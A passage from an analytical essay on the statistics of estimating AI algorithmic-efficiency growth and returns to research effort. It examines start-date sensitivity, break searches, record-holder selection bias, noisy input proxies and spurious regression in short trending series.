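| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 25× |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 44× |

The first and last rows give a growth rate of 0.54 a year, or a doubling every 15.4 months. A line fitted to all six rows gives 0.53, or a doubling every 15.8 months, which matches the published figure of 16 months. The two methods agree partly because AlexNet has high leverage in the fit. An error in AlexNet's computation figure changes the fitted slope by 87 percent as much as it changes the two-point rate.

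That first measurement depends on when AlexNet's training ended. Hernandez and Brown note that the model had reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If training had ended there, they would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. The two-point rate would fall to 0.49, and the doubling time would rise to 17 months.

The choice of learning-rate schedule, which sets how much a model changes at each step of training, matters more. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every model they trained except AlexNet, because without smoothing, many models reached the target at exactly the 31st pass, when the schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. Smoothing often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Over the six years from AlexNet to ShuffleNet v2, a factor of that size accounts for 0.11 to 0.23 a year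 of the measured rate of 0.53.

For language models, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 700-fold gain in matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026, which is also calculated from only two points. Because the dates don't include months, the interval could be anything from just over six years to nearly eight, and the annual growth rate anything from 0.82 to 1.09. A tenfold gain in the first five years and a 70-fold gain in the last two would produce the same total, with annual growth rates of 0.46 and 2.1.

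### Sixteen months or nine

Erdil and Besiroglu found a halving time of nine months for image classifiers, much shorter than the 16 months Hernandez and Brown found. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) says the later study extended the earlier analysis to 2022 and found an even faster rate. That description suggests that progress sped up after 2019.

Dates alone could explain the gap only if progress sped up a great deal after 2019. The unrounded halving time of 8.95 months is a growth rate of 0.93 a year in natural log units, or 9.3 over ten years. The 44-fold gain accounts for 3.8 of that by 2019. The other 5.5 would have to come in the last three years, at 1.84 a year, more than three times the earlier pace.

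Erdil and Besiroglu can't confirm or rule out a change in the rate of progress, because their formula assumes a constant rate. They would have preferred to estimate efficiency separately for each year, but they had too few models, and most were from later years. They warn readers not to conclude that progress was constant.

They attribute the gap to a difference in method and give two reasons, one of which is the bias from an easy target such as AlexNet's accuracy. But their own model gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's 63 percent, and 7.5 months at 70 percent. The choice of target therefore can't explain the difference between nine months and 16 at AlexNet's level. It matters a great deal near the top of the scale, where the halving time falls to 0.67 months at 88 percent accuracy.

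Hernandez and Brown also checked a harder target, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 model, and found a 17-month doubling time. This check uses two models, and the public list has problems with both endpoints. It dates ResNet-50 to January 2015, 11 months before the ResNet paper appeared. With the listed tenfold gain, correcting the date shortens the doubling time from 16 months to about 12 and a half. However, the list's computation figures imply a 23-fold gain. If those figures are right, the doubling time with the corrected date is about nine months.

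The other reason Erdil and Besiroglu give is that Hernandez and Brown retrained most of the old models with modern software, so the old models may have benefited from later improvements. Hernandez and Brown's version of AlexNet probably started training from better initial values than the original did, which would make AlexNet look too efficient and understate later progress. Faster software libraries are a weaker explanation, because they reduce the time a calculation takes but not the number of operations it contains. They would affect Erdil and Besiroglu's figures only where the two inferred a model's computation from its training time.

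Sampling error could also explain the whole gap, since Erdil and Besiroglu's 95 percent interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months includes 16. A researcher could separate the effect of dates from that of method by refitting their formula to only the models published by May 2019. Without that calculation, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to dates.

The choice still has a large effect on r. For any given growth rate of research input, replacing the nine-month figure with the 16-month one multiplies r by 8.95/16 ≈ 0.56. If research input doubles every year, r falls from 1.34 to 0.75, from above the simplest threshold to below it. Erdil and Besiroglu's interval alone implies values from 0.47 to 3.4.

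### A capability trend with three start dates

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks models' time horizon, the length of task a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon measures capability, which can rise through more computation as well as better algorithms, so its growth rate isn't an estimate of g_A. But it shows how much a start date can matter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three periods and two sets of tasks.

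| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17× |

Moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 more than doubles the growth rate, while changing the tasks raises it by about a quarter at most. The new-task estimate starting in 2019 includes only three models from before 2023: GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR kept their scores from the old tasks instead of retesting them. Including these three models is therefore enough to lengthen the doubling time from 131 to 196 days.

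The change of tasks also lowered the estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, from 289 to 320 minutes. Because these models are at the two ends of the trend, both changes steepen it. The doubling time calculated from these two models alone falls from 172 to 151 days.

An analytical error can have a similar effect. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry describes a correction, made after the January table, that cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed earlier ones less. If the last model's horizon falls by 20 percent and the first one's doesn't change, the growth rate calculated from those two models drops by 0.11 per year if they are two years apart, but by only 0.03 if they are seven years apart.

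METR's 95 percent interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days with the new tasks. METR calculated it by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the models' attempts at them, so it reflects uncertainty about the tasks but not about the start date. The table has no interval for the period since 2024.

### Searching for a break

Doubling times like these suggest that the trend broke around 2024, but the strength of that evidence depends partly on how the analyst chose the date.

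A small change in the split date can reverse the apparent trend in the six AlexNet records. If we split them at MobileNet, in April 2017, growth rises from 0.49 per year before the split to 0.66 per year after it. If we split them at ShuffleNet, 77 days later, growth falls from 0.60 to 0.39.

Suppose yearly growth varies at random around a constant average, and an analyst compares average growth before and after a break date. If the analyst chose the date in advance, the difference will exceed 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only 5 percent of the time. Trying many dates and keeping the one with the most significant difference makes a false break more likely. With ten independent comparisons, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. Comparisons at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so they aren't independent, and the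 chance rises more slowly. Even so, an analyst who searches the middle 70 percent of a long series will find a false break roughly a third of the time.

Tests for an unknown break date allow for the search. They work as follows:

1. Choose the range of possible dates in advance, leaving out the ends of the series, where one side of the split would have too few observations.
2. Compare growth before and after every date in that range, and record the largest difference in standard errors.
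3. Compare this maximum with the maxima that the same search would produce in series without a break.

Searching the middle 70 percent of a long series for a single change in average growth raises the 5 percent cut-off from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.95. A break of 2.5 standard errors therefore fails the test, even though it exceeds the usual cut-off.

Short series need their own cut-off, because this figure assumes many observations. The analyst can simulate thousands of histories with one constant growth rate and the same amount of noise, run the full search for a break on each, and use as the cut-off the value that only 5 percent of the maxima exceed. The simulation should also reproduce any tendency for good years to follow one another, because such runs can look like breaks. A simpler safeguard is to state the suspected date and test it only on later models.

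### Keeping only the record-holders

The trends from Hernandez and Brown and from METR both follow the best models at each date. This makes sense for measuring the frontier, but random errors can then look like progress, and this bias tends to grow as researchers test more models.

Suppose 16 models are equally efficient, and the computation recorded for each is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the lowest of the 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations below the mean. The best recorded model will then seem about 3.4 times as efficient as a typical one (1.77 × 0.69 ≈ 1.22 on the natural-log scale). If the series starts with a typical model and ends seven years later with the record, the measured growth rate is 0.17 a year even though efficiency hasn't improved. The bias would disappear if the starting point were also the best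 of 16 models, because the two errors would cancel on average.

Hernandez and Brown published figures for 16 models, ten of which never held the record. If we date those ten by their papers, a line fitted through all 16 gives growth of 0.61 a year, compared with 0.53 for the records alone. Several of the models from 2014 to 2016 aimed at higher accuracy and took a lot of computation to reach AlexNet's level, while nearly all the later ones were designed to be compact. The rate for all 16 therefore partly reflects a change in what researchers were trying to build.

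Selection also makes the trend look more precise than it is. The usual formula gives the slope a standard error of 0.04 for the six records and 0.11 for all 16 models. The formula assumes independent errors around the line, but each record must beat the last, which removes much of the scatter.

The record also improves in steps. The day before MobileNet appeared, GoogLeNet still held the record with a 4.3-fold gain, and average growth since AlexNet was 0.30 a year; a day later, it was 0.49. A window that ends on the date of a new record always includes the latest jump but none of the wait for the next one. Fixing calendar dates in advance avoids this bias, although a large jump near either end will still affect the result.

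### Reporting every admissible window

A researcher can report the growth rate for every pair of start and end dates that meets a rule set in advance, instead of defending a single pair. The rule might require a minimum time between the dates, a minimum number of models and reliable measurements at both ends. The table does this for the AlexNet records, with start dates down the side and end dates across the top. It uses the dates of the records because the published series changes on those dates.

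| Start | Sept 2014 | April 2017 | July 2017 | June 2018 | May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Sept 2014 | | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| April 2017 | | | 3.07 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| July 2017 | | | | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| June 2018 | | | | | 0.62 |

Growth ranges from 0.18 to 3.07 a year across all 15 windows. It ranges from 0.36 to 0.66 across the ten windows of at least two years, and from 0.49 to 0.60 across the five of at least four years.

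These ranges are not confidence intervals, because the windows overlap and share measurements. The variation also does not show that the true rate changed, because a constant rate could produce most of the spread among the windows of two years or more. The records scatter around their fitted line by about 0.21 on the logarithmic scale. If both endpoints have independent errors of that size, a rate measured over two and a half years has a standard error of √2 × 0.21/2.5 ≈ 0.12.

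Calculating r for a window requires the growth of research input over the same years. If input doubled every year, windows of at least two years would give an r of 0.53 to 0.95, and windows of at least four years would give 0.71 to 0.86. None reaches the 1.34 implied by Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate. Choosing different dates within 2012 to 2019 therefore can't reconcile the two studies, unless the window is so short that a single new model determines the result.

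## What noisy measures of research effort do to the estimate

Counts of authors, staff or chips measure research input only roughly, and errors in its measured growth rate cause errors in r. How much an error distorts r depends on whether the error varies randomly from year to year or builds up over time, and on whether r comes from a regression or from dividing two growth rates.

### Random error in the input

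Suppose a researcher wants to know how an outcome y, such as the logarithm of efficiency growth, responds to x, the logarithm of research input. The true relationship is y = a + λx plus noise, but the researcher observes w = x + e instead of x. The error e is classical, meaning that it averages zero and is unrelated to both x and the noise.

In a large sample, the slope of a regression with one explanatory variable equals the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w:

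slope → λ var(x) / (var(x) + var(e)) = κλ

The measurement error drops out of the slope's numerator because it is uncorrelated with y, but it stays in the denominator because it adds to the variance of the measured values. The reliability ratio κ is the share of that variance that is true variation. It is below 1 whenever there is error, so the estimated slope shrinks towards zero, an effect known as attenuation. Collecting more observations of the same quality brings the estimate closer to κλ, not to λ.

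The same measurement error can shrink the estimated slope slightly or severely, depending on how much the true x varies. Suppose there are ten yearly observations, with a typical error of 0.3 in each logarithm, or about 35 percent. If log input grows by 0.5 a year, the ten true values have a variance of 0.5² × 8.25 ≈ 2.06, where 8.25 is the variance of ten consecutive years. Then κ = 2.06/(2.06 + 0.09) ≈ 0.96, so the slope shrinks by only 4 percent.

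Suppose the researcher uses yearly changes instead, and true growth varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true variance is 0.01. Each change contains the errors of two years, so the error variance is 2 × 0.09 = 0.18. That gives κ = 0.01/0.19 ≈ 0.05, so the estimate would be about 0.03 if the true λ were 0.5.

In levels, the trend accounts for nearly all the variance in measured effort, so the errors are relatively small. Removing the trend removes most of the true variation but leaves all of the error. A high κ in levels is therefore only weakly reassuring, because it mostly reflects a rise in effort over a decade when many other things also rose.

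Adding another explanatory variable can remove the trend too. *Classical Measurement Error* (2019), a post on an econometrics blog, points out that attenuation depends on the variance of the measured variable that the other variables leave unexplained. If they explain a share R² of it, the fraction of the slope that survives is

1 − (1 − κ)/(1 − R²)

The growth regression for r includes ln A, which usually rises with ln I. For US productivity, Erdil and colleagues report a correlation of 0.974 between the two, so R² is about 0.95. If the measure of US research had a κ of 0.96, the estimated λ would be about a fifth of the true value.

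Attenuation matters for a test that Erdil and colleagues consider the minimum for any input measure, which is whether the data can rule out λ = 0. Research spending in the United States fails this test. If research had no effect on productivity, there would still be about a 13 percent chance of their measure improving the fit at least as much as it does. For the Stockfish chess engine, the chance is 0.4 percent. Erdil and colleagues rightly conclude that the US data give only weak evidence that the measured input influences productivity, but attenuation could produce the same result even if research drove all productivity growth.

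Measurement error can bias the ratio r = λ/β less than it biases λ. When error shrinks the estimated λ, the coefficient on ln A picks up part of the effect of research, because A shares the trend in research input, and this lowers the estimated β too. Near the steady path, both estimates shrink by the same proportion, so the error cancels from r. The estimate of r is then centred on the true value but very imprecise, because it divides one number near zero by another.

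### Longer intervals and persistent errors

Economists met this problem in panel data, which follow many firms or people over several years. Comparing each firm with itself removes permanent differences between firms, but the resulting slopes often looked too small. Griliches and Hausman, in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data*, showed that the slope in yearly changes tends to

λ (1 − 2σ²/var(Δw))

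where σ² is the variance of the error and var(Δw) is the variance of the measured changes. With the numbers above, this is λ(1 − 0.18/0.19), the same 5 percent as before.

Their formula suggests using longer intervals. A five-year change contains only two errors, one at each end, while the true changes accumulate over all five years. If the yearly deviations from trend are independent, five-year changes have a true variance of 0.05, and κ rises to 0.05/0.23 ≈ 0.22. Comparing slopes from two interval lengths also gives two equations for the two unknowns, λ and σ². But Griliches and Hausman derived their results for a large number of firms. Ten yearly values from a single field contain only five overlapping five-year changes, so the comparison would be mostly noise.

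Errors that persist matter less in yearly changes, because much of the error cancels when one year's value is subtracted from the next. If each year's error has a correlation of ρ with the next, the error variance in the changes is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Griliches and Hausman give the example of a firm's capital stock when equipment lasts 20 years. A mistake in recording one year's investment stays in the total for two decades, which makes ρ about 0.95. At that ρ, κ for the yearly changes in the earlier example rises from 0.05 to 0.53.

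Errors in counts of AI researchers seem likely to persist. A database that fails to label a certain kind of paper as machine learning will probably fail to do so again next year. This persistence reduces attenuation, but the error can also grow over time.

### Proxies that grow at the wrong rate

A proxy P for research input can go wrong in three ways at once:

ln P = ln I + c + δt + e

The constant c covers a proxy that always records, say, half of all research. It has no effect on growth rates. The random error e matters less as the series gets longer. The drift δ (delta) is the yearly amount by which the proxy outgrows true effort, and it goes straight into the estimate:

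estimated r = g_A/(g_I + δ) = r × g_I/g_P

Here g_P is the growth rate of the proxy. With ten yearly observations and true growth of 0.5, as before, a random error of 0.3 gives the fitted growth rate a standard error of 0.3/√82.5 ≈ 0.03, or about 7 percent of the growth rate. But if g_P is 0.8, r comes out at 0.5/0.8 ≈ 63 percent of its true value. Twenty yearly observations would reduce the standard error to about 0.01, but r would still be about 63 percent of its true value.

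A given drift distorts the estimate most where research grows slowly. The table starts from the ratios of growth rates, r, that Erdil and colleagues calculated for four fields using author counts as the input. Dividing efficiency growth by r gives the growth of each author count. The last two columns show the effect of an error of 0.03 a year in that growth. Such an error could arise if, for instance, a database of papers gradually became more complete.

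| Field | Growth of author count, per year | r by division | r if the count grows 0.03 too fast | r if the count grows 0.03 too slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.64 | 1.45 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 | 1.66 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 0.08 | 4.17 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Linear programming | 0.07 | 1.51 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

The two older fields have longer data series, but these help little if nobody can measure input growth to within a few percentage points.

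Drift is a larger concern in the two younger fields. Erdil and colleagues warn that a narrow measure of input can grow much faster than a broad one in a new field, because it starts from a lower base. Their count for computer vision covers only deep-learning papers, and some of those papers' authors had worked on vision for years before switching to deep learning. If such switching accounts for half of the count's growth, and if the earlier work also counts as effort, input grew at 0.32 a year and r is 2.9 instead of 1.45. Whether the earlier work should count depends on what research feeds into A, which we can't determine from the data on authors.

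Research spending can also grow faster than research effort, since a rising budget may pay for higher salaries instead of more research. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing spending by wages. For the United States, the wage series is the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, but graduates in 2015 were not the same kind of worker as graduates in 1949. Erdil and colleagues also cite an argument that the researchers a growing field adds may be less productive than the average one. If so, spending divided by wages overstates the growth of effort and makes the estimate of r too low.

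A proxy can also grow more slowly than the research input it stands for. Author counts leave out the computation that researchers use for experiments. If that computation grows faster than the number of authors, total input also grows faster than the count, and dividing by the count's growth rate makes the estimate of r too high.

### Papers, laboratories and spillovers

For language models, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill compared two kinds of input measure in 2025 and found serious faults in both. They began with the number of papers that covered both natural language processing and deep learning. This count leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, work on computer vision heavily inspired the transformer's use of residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry information past a layer of the network. Adding every vision paper would include such ideas, but most of those papers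 have little to do with language models.

Their alternative used staff and computation at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at 0.85 a year and spending on computation at 1.3. To combine them, Ho and Whitfill weighted each by its share of the research budget. They put the share of computation at between 59 and 75 percent, with a central value of 67 percent, so input growth is

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

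Moving the share across its whole range changes this only from 1.12 to 1.19. Leaving out one input matters more, since an r based on staff alone would be about 50 percent higher than one based on computation alone.

When research effort is measured by papers, the entire 90 percent credible interval for r lies above 1, but the laboratory measure gives a central value slightly below 1. The two measures cover different periods, so a change in the pace of research could explain part of the difference.

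The laboratory measure leaves out universities and other companies, whose ideas OpenAI also uses. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and computation have probably grown more slowly at universities than at the leading laboratories. If so, including universities would lower g_I and raise r.

How far r would rise depends on how much outside research contributes. Suppose effective effort is the sum of work inside and outside the laboratory, growing at 1.15 and 0.3 a year respectively. If each supplied half of the total at the start, the total grows at an average of 0.94 a year over three years, and r is 1.2 times the laboratory-based value. If outside work supplied nine tenths at the start, the total grows at an average of 0.56 a year, and r roughly doubles. Nobody has measured these shares, but Ho and Whitfill give a reason to prefer a smaller outside contribution, since ideas from outside may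 not work at the scale of the largest models.

Even the laboratory figures involve guesses. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The headcounts in their data don't separate researchers from operations and product staff. A press report said OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year to estimate research computation.

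If such ratios are wrong but constant, the error only changes the constant c and does not affect growth rates, as Whitfill and Wu note for the headcounts. A ratio that changes over time, however, would distort growth rates. If researchers fell from 80 to 50 percent of a company's staff over four years, total headcount would overstate the growth of research staff by ln(1.6)/4 ≈ 0.12 a year.

Whitfill and Wu use these data to estimate how easily labour can replace computation in research, rather than to estimate r, but their results show how much the choice of proxy can matter. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of computation to labour that goes with a one percent change in their relative price. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of computation would hold research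 back. Their main estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 by the usual method and 0.66 by Monte Carlo simulation. Calculating the price of computation in another way gives 0.89, which is lower by more than two and a half of the larger standard errors. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but the estimates are on opposite sides of 1. The lower one is too imprecise to rule out a value of exactly 1.

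### Error in efficiency on both sides

The growth regression uses ln A as an explanatory variable, and its outcome is the logarithm of the gain in ln A from one date to the next. An error in A therefore affects both sides of the regression, so the resulting bias differs from ordinary attenuation.

Suppose the recorded value of ln A at date t contains an independent error u_t with variance s². The recorded gain from t to t + 1 then contains the error u_{t+1} − u_t. If m is the average gain per period, the logarithm of the gain, on the left side, has an error of about (u_{t+1} − u_t)/m. So u_t appears with a plus sign on the right and a minus sign on the left. When recorded efficiency is too high at one date, the next gain looks too small, as it would if ideas were getting harder to find.

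Let V be the variance of true ln A that remains after removing whatever the inputs explain. The derivation takes three steps:

- The variance of recorded ln A, after the same adjustment, is V + s².
- Its covariance with the left side is −βV − s²/m.
- Dividing the covariance by the variance and reversing the sign gives the estimate of β.

estimated β → (βV + s²/m) / (V + s²)

This is a weighted average of the true β and 1/m. With β = 0.5, V = 0.2, s² = 0.25 and m = 1.1 (efficiency tripling each period), the average is (0.1 + 0.227)/0.45 ≈ 0.73. An s² of 0.25 means a typical error of about 65 percent in A, smaller than the factor of two assumed in earlier examples.

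The step that takes the logarithm is an approximation, and these errors are not small. With normal errors, about 6 percent of recorded gains would be negative and have no logarithm. If the researcher drops them and the true gain stays close to m, an exact calculation gives 0.74, so the approximation holds up well here. It gets worse with shorter intervals. Halving the interval halves m, and the formula then gives a β of about 1.2, while roughly a fifth of recorded gains are negative. Cutting the same history into more pieces thus adds observations and bias together. (A short series can also bias β when every measurement is exact, which is a separate problem.)

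Whether an overstated β makes r too low depends on how the researcher treats λ. Some studies assume a value for λ. If λ is known to be 0.5 in this example, the true r is 1, but the overstated β gives an estimate of 0.5/0.73 ≈ 0.69.

If the regression estimates λ as well, the error in A affects both exponents. Let π be the slope of ln A on ln I, which is close to g_A/g_I when both series trend upwards. The estimated λ changes by π times the error in β, and the estimate of r becomes

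(β/b) × r + (1 − β/b) × π

where b is the estimated β. The weights in the example are 0.69 and 0.31. On the steady path π equals r, so the ratio comes out right even though both exponents are wrong. Off the path, noise in A drags the regression back towards g_A/g_I, the simple ratio that it was meant to improve on. For Stockfish, where that ratio is 2.4, a regression with these weights would give about 1.3 if the refined estimate of 0.83 were the truth, so here the noise would make r too high.

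Persistent errors can reverse the bias in β as well. If successive errors have correlation ρ, the term s²/m becomes (1 − ρ)s²/m. In the example, the bias changes sign at ρ = 0.45, and with ρ = 0.9 the estimated β falls to 0.27, about half the true value. Errors in A may well be that persistent, because outside estimates of training computation often reuse the same assumptions from one model to the next. A researcher can't determine the direction of the bias without information about ρ.

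### Bounds from reverse regression

One response to noise in the input is to run a reverse regression, which regresses input on the outcome and inverts the slope to give a second estimate of λ. If the error is classical, the ordinary regression underestimates λ and the reverse regression overestimates it, so in a large sample the true value lies between the two estimates. The method needs no extra data and no knowledge of the error variance.

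The lower bound divided by the upper bound equals R², the share of variance that the fitted line explains. In the example with yearly changes, R² can't exceed 0.05 even if only research effort affects the outcome, so the upper bound is at least 19 times the lower one.

In levels, the bounds are much closer together. On the steady path, the slope of ln A on ln I is r itself, and a correlation of 0.974, as in the US data, puts the two bounds only 5 percent apart. This precision is misleading because, if the proxy drifts, both regressions give a slope that is wrong by nearly the same factor, and the true r lies outside the bounds. Reverse regression can be used on any AI series with several dated values, but it can only bound the effect of random errors.

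### A second proxy as an instrument

A second noisy measure of research effort can remove the attenuation caused by noise in the first. Suppose a paper count and a headcount each equal true log input, x, plus an error, and the two errors are independent. The covariance of the headcount with the outcome is λ var(x), and its covariance with the paper count is var(x). Dividing the first by the second gives λ with no attenuation. Economists call the headcount an instrument in this calculation.

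The independence assumption is doubtful for AI, because a surge of interest in a topic can lead researchers to relabel existing work and companies to reclassify existing staff, so that both counts rise too much in the same year. Yearly changes also contain too little usable variation. If both proxies have a κ of 0.05 in yearly changes, their correlation is also 0.05, which takes roughly 1,400 observations to detect. The two proxies are strongly correlated in levels, but only because they share a trend, and any drift remains in the estimate.

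An earlier value of the same proxy could also serve as an instrument. Griliches and Hausman explain that this can work when measurement errors are unrelated over time, although permanent differences between firms complicate it in panel data. Lagged author counts would not be valid instruments if labelling errors persist.

Researchers also use instruments when effort and progress affect each other, for example because promising fields attract more people. Erdil and colleagues looked for a variable that affects Stockfish's progress only through effort, but found none with enough data and a plausible justification. Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument for the relative price of labour and computation, and their main estimate rose from 2.58 to 2.77. Correcting for attenuation would raise the estimate, but the change is smaller than the standard error and could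 equally come from the feedback they were trying to remove.

The instrument for error in A would be a second measurement of efficiency, perhaps from other benchmarks. But both measurements would usually rely on the same outside estimates of training computation, so they would share their largest error.

### Known reliability

A researcher who knows κ can correct the estimated slope by dividing it by κ. In the example with yearly changes, 0.026/0.053 gives the true value of 0.5. The correction also multiplies the standard error by 19, so the confidence interval is centred in the right place but is far wider.

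When κ is low, small errors in it change the corrected λ a great deal. If the researcher knows only that κ lies between 0.03 and 0.10, the corrected λ could be anything from 0.26 to 0.88. To estimate κ, a researcher needs measurements of both the proxy and true effort for the same cases. AI companies could compile these from payroll and computing records, but outsiders do not have them.

### Simulation-extrapolation

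Another method deliberately makes the data worse to learn how error affects the result. Cook and Stefanski (1994), in *Simulation-Extrapolation Estimation in Parametric Measurement Error Models*, set out the approach, and Stefanski and Cook (1993), in *Simulation-Extrapolation*, explained why it works by relating it to an older technique for reducing bias. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the slope from the data as they are.
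2. Add random errors to the noisy variable, with a variance ζ (zeta) times that of the original error, and estimate the slope again. Repeat this many times and average the results.
3. Do the same for several values of ζ, commonly between 0 and 2, and fit a curve to the averages.
4. Extend the curve back to ζ = −1, where the total error variance would be zero.

If κ is two thirds, the average slope is 0.67λ with no added error, 0.50λ at ζ = 1 and 0.40λ at ζ = 2. A quadratic curve through these three points reaches 0.90λ at ζ = −1, which removes most of the bias. Stefanski and Cook note that quadratic curves tend to correct too little. If κ is 0.05, the same procedure raises the estimate only from 0.05λ to 0.09λ.

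The method is appealing here because it does not need a separate formula for each kind of error. Carroll, Ruppert and colleagues recommend it in *Simulation Extrapolation* for any error process that a computer can simulate. A researcher can add errors to A, recalculate both sides of the growth regression and see how β changes. *Nonparametric simulation extrapolation for measurement error models* (2021) extends the method to errors that don't follow a normal distribution, which would help if the figures for a few training runs were badly wrong.

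In the earlier example with error in A, the formula gives an estimated β of 0.73 with no added error, 0.79 at ζ = 1 and 0.82 at ζ = 2. A quadratic through these points gives 0.63 at ζ = −1, less than halfway back to the true 0.5. A curve with the same shape as the formula would recover 0.5 exactly, but only if the formula is right. The added errors are also a problem because they make nearly a fifth of the gains negative at ζ = 2.

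Simulation-extrapolation requires knowing the variance of the error and, for A, the correlation between successive errors. Neither can be estimated confidently from existing AI data. A researcher can still try a range of assumed values and report how the estimate changes. This is feasible for Stockfish, which has 255 observations, but not for fields with only a single average growth rate.

Those fields calculate r by division, so drift in the proxy is the main danger, and none of these methods removes it. Correcting drift requires measuring true effort on at least two dates. If an AI company disclosed the size of its research staff and the amount of computation it used for experiments in 2022 and 2025, outsiders could calculate how fast their own estimates of each had drifted over those three years. They would still have to estimate how much the company had learned from research done elsewhere.

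## Short trending series and false relationships

Even if researchers had exact records of algorithmic efficiency and research effort, a decade of yearly data could mislead them, because two series that both rise look related whether or not one affects the other. Estimates of λ and β would also be biased because the series are short.

### Unrelated series that fit closely

In the 1920s the statistician Udny Yule shuffled playing cards to produce independent series of random numbers. *Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009) recounts that correlations between these series stayed near zero, but correlations between their running totals were often close to 1. Statisticians call a running total of random steps a random walk. The logarithm of efficiency is also a running total, since each year's gain is added to the previous year's level.

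Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated unrelated random walks of 50 observations, regressed one on another and tested for a relationship at the 5 percent level. The test falsely found a relationship in 76 of 100 trials, when it should have done so in about five. With five unrelated explanatory variables, it found one in 96 of 100. The average R² was 0.26 with one explanatory variable and 0.59 with five.

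The usual standard error formula is valid only when each observation's error is independent of the others, but in a random walk most of the error carries over from the previous observation. In Granger and Newbold's simulations, the formula gave standard errors that were too small by a factor of 5.6. A slope would have needed to be about 11 of these standard errors from zero, rather than two, to be significant.

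Longer series make the problem worse. Phillips (1986), in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics*, proved that the t-ratio, which is the slope divided by its standard error, grows with the square root of the number of observations, and that R² doesn't shrink towards zero. In simulations from *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026), 40 percent of pairs with 2,000 observations had a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. Using Spearman's correlation, which replaces the values with their ranks, reduced that only to 37 percent.

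These random walks had no overall direction, whereas efficiency and research effort both drift strongly upward. Whelan (2011), in *Spurious Regressions and Cointegration*, shows that the slope between two unrelated drifting series tends towards the ratio of their drifts. He simulated series of 500 observations with drifts of 0.2 and 0.1, and regressed the first on the second without a constant. The average slope was 2.0 and the average t-ratio was 233. For AI the ratio of drifts is g_A/g_I, so regressing ln A on ln I would give roughly the same r as dividing the growth rates, even if effort had no effect on progress.

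Suppose that over ten yearly observations, efficiency triples each year on average and research input doubles. Yearly growth varies at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for efficiency and 0.2 for input, and neither series affects the other.

- The trends contribute about 100 to the sum of squared deviations of ln A from its average, and about 40 to that of ln I.
- Around a fitted straight line, a random walk whose steps have variance σ² leaves an average sum of squares of σ²(n² − 4)/15. With n = 10 that is 1.6 for ln A and 0.26 for ln I.
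- The regression of ln A on ln I therefore has an R² of about 0.98, a slope of about 1.58 and a t-ratio of about 19.

With ten observations, any t-ratio above 2.31 counts as significant, so a false finding is almost certain. Regressing ln A on the calendar year would give an R² of about 0.985, slightly higher than regressing it on effort.

The regression's standard error for the slope is also much too small. It is about 0.08, but the ratio of the two fitted trends would vary by about 0.30 across reruns of the decade. The 95 percent interval should run from about 1.0 to 2.2, rather than the reported 1.4 to 1.8.

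If effort did drive progress, R² would also be close to 1. A close fit between ln A and ln I is therefore very weak evidence that effort matters. Better evidence would come from years when effort departed from its trend and efficiency growth responded.

### What ten correlated years are worth

Good and bad years for research may come in runs. A new architecture, for instance, can bring several years of easy improvements. Let ρ be the correlation between one year's deviation from average growth and the next year's. If the correlation fades by the same factor each year, the effective sample size for estimating an average is roughly

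n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

Ten observations with autocorrelation ρ = 0.6 count as 10 × 0.4/1.6 = 2.5 independent ones. This formula is an approximation for long series, and an exact calculation for ten observations gives 3.1.

This can change the conclusion about r. In the earlier example, where efficiency triples and input doubles each year, ten independent years of data give a range for r of about 1.1 to 2.0, which is above the threshold of 1. With an effective sample of 2.5 years, the standard error doubles and the range widens to about 0.7 to 2.5, which includes the threshold.

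For the correlation between two unrelated series, the corresponding formula uses the product of their serial correlations. Granger and Newbold cite a result by the statistician Maurice Kendall, that the variance of the correlation is about

(1 + ρ₁ρ₂) / (n(1 − ρ₁ρ₂))

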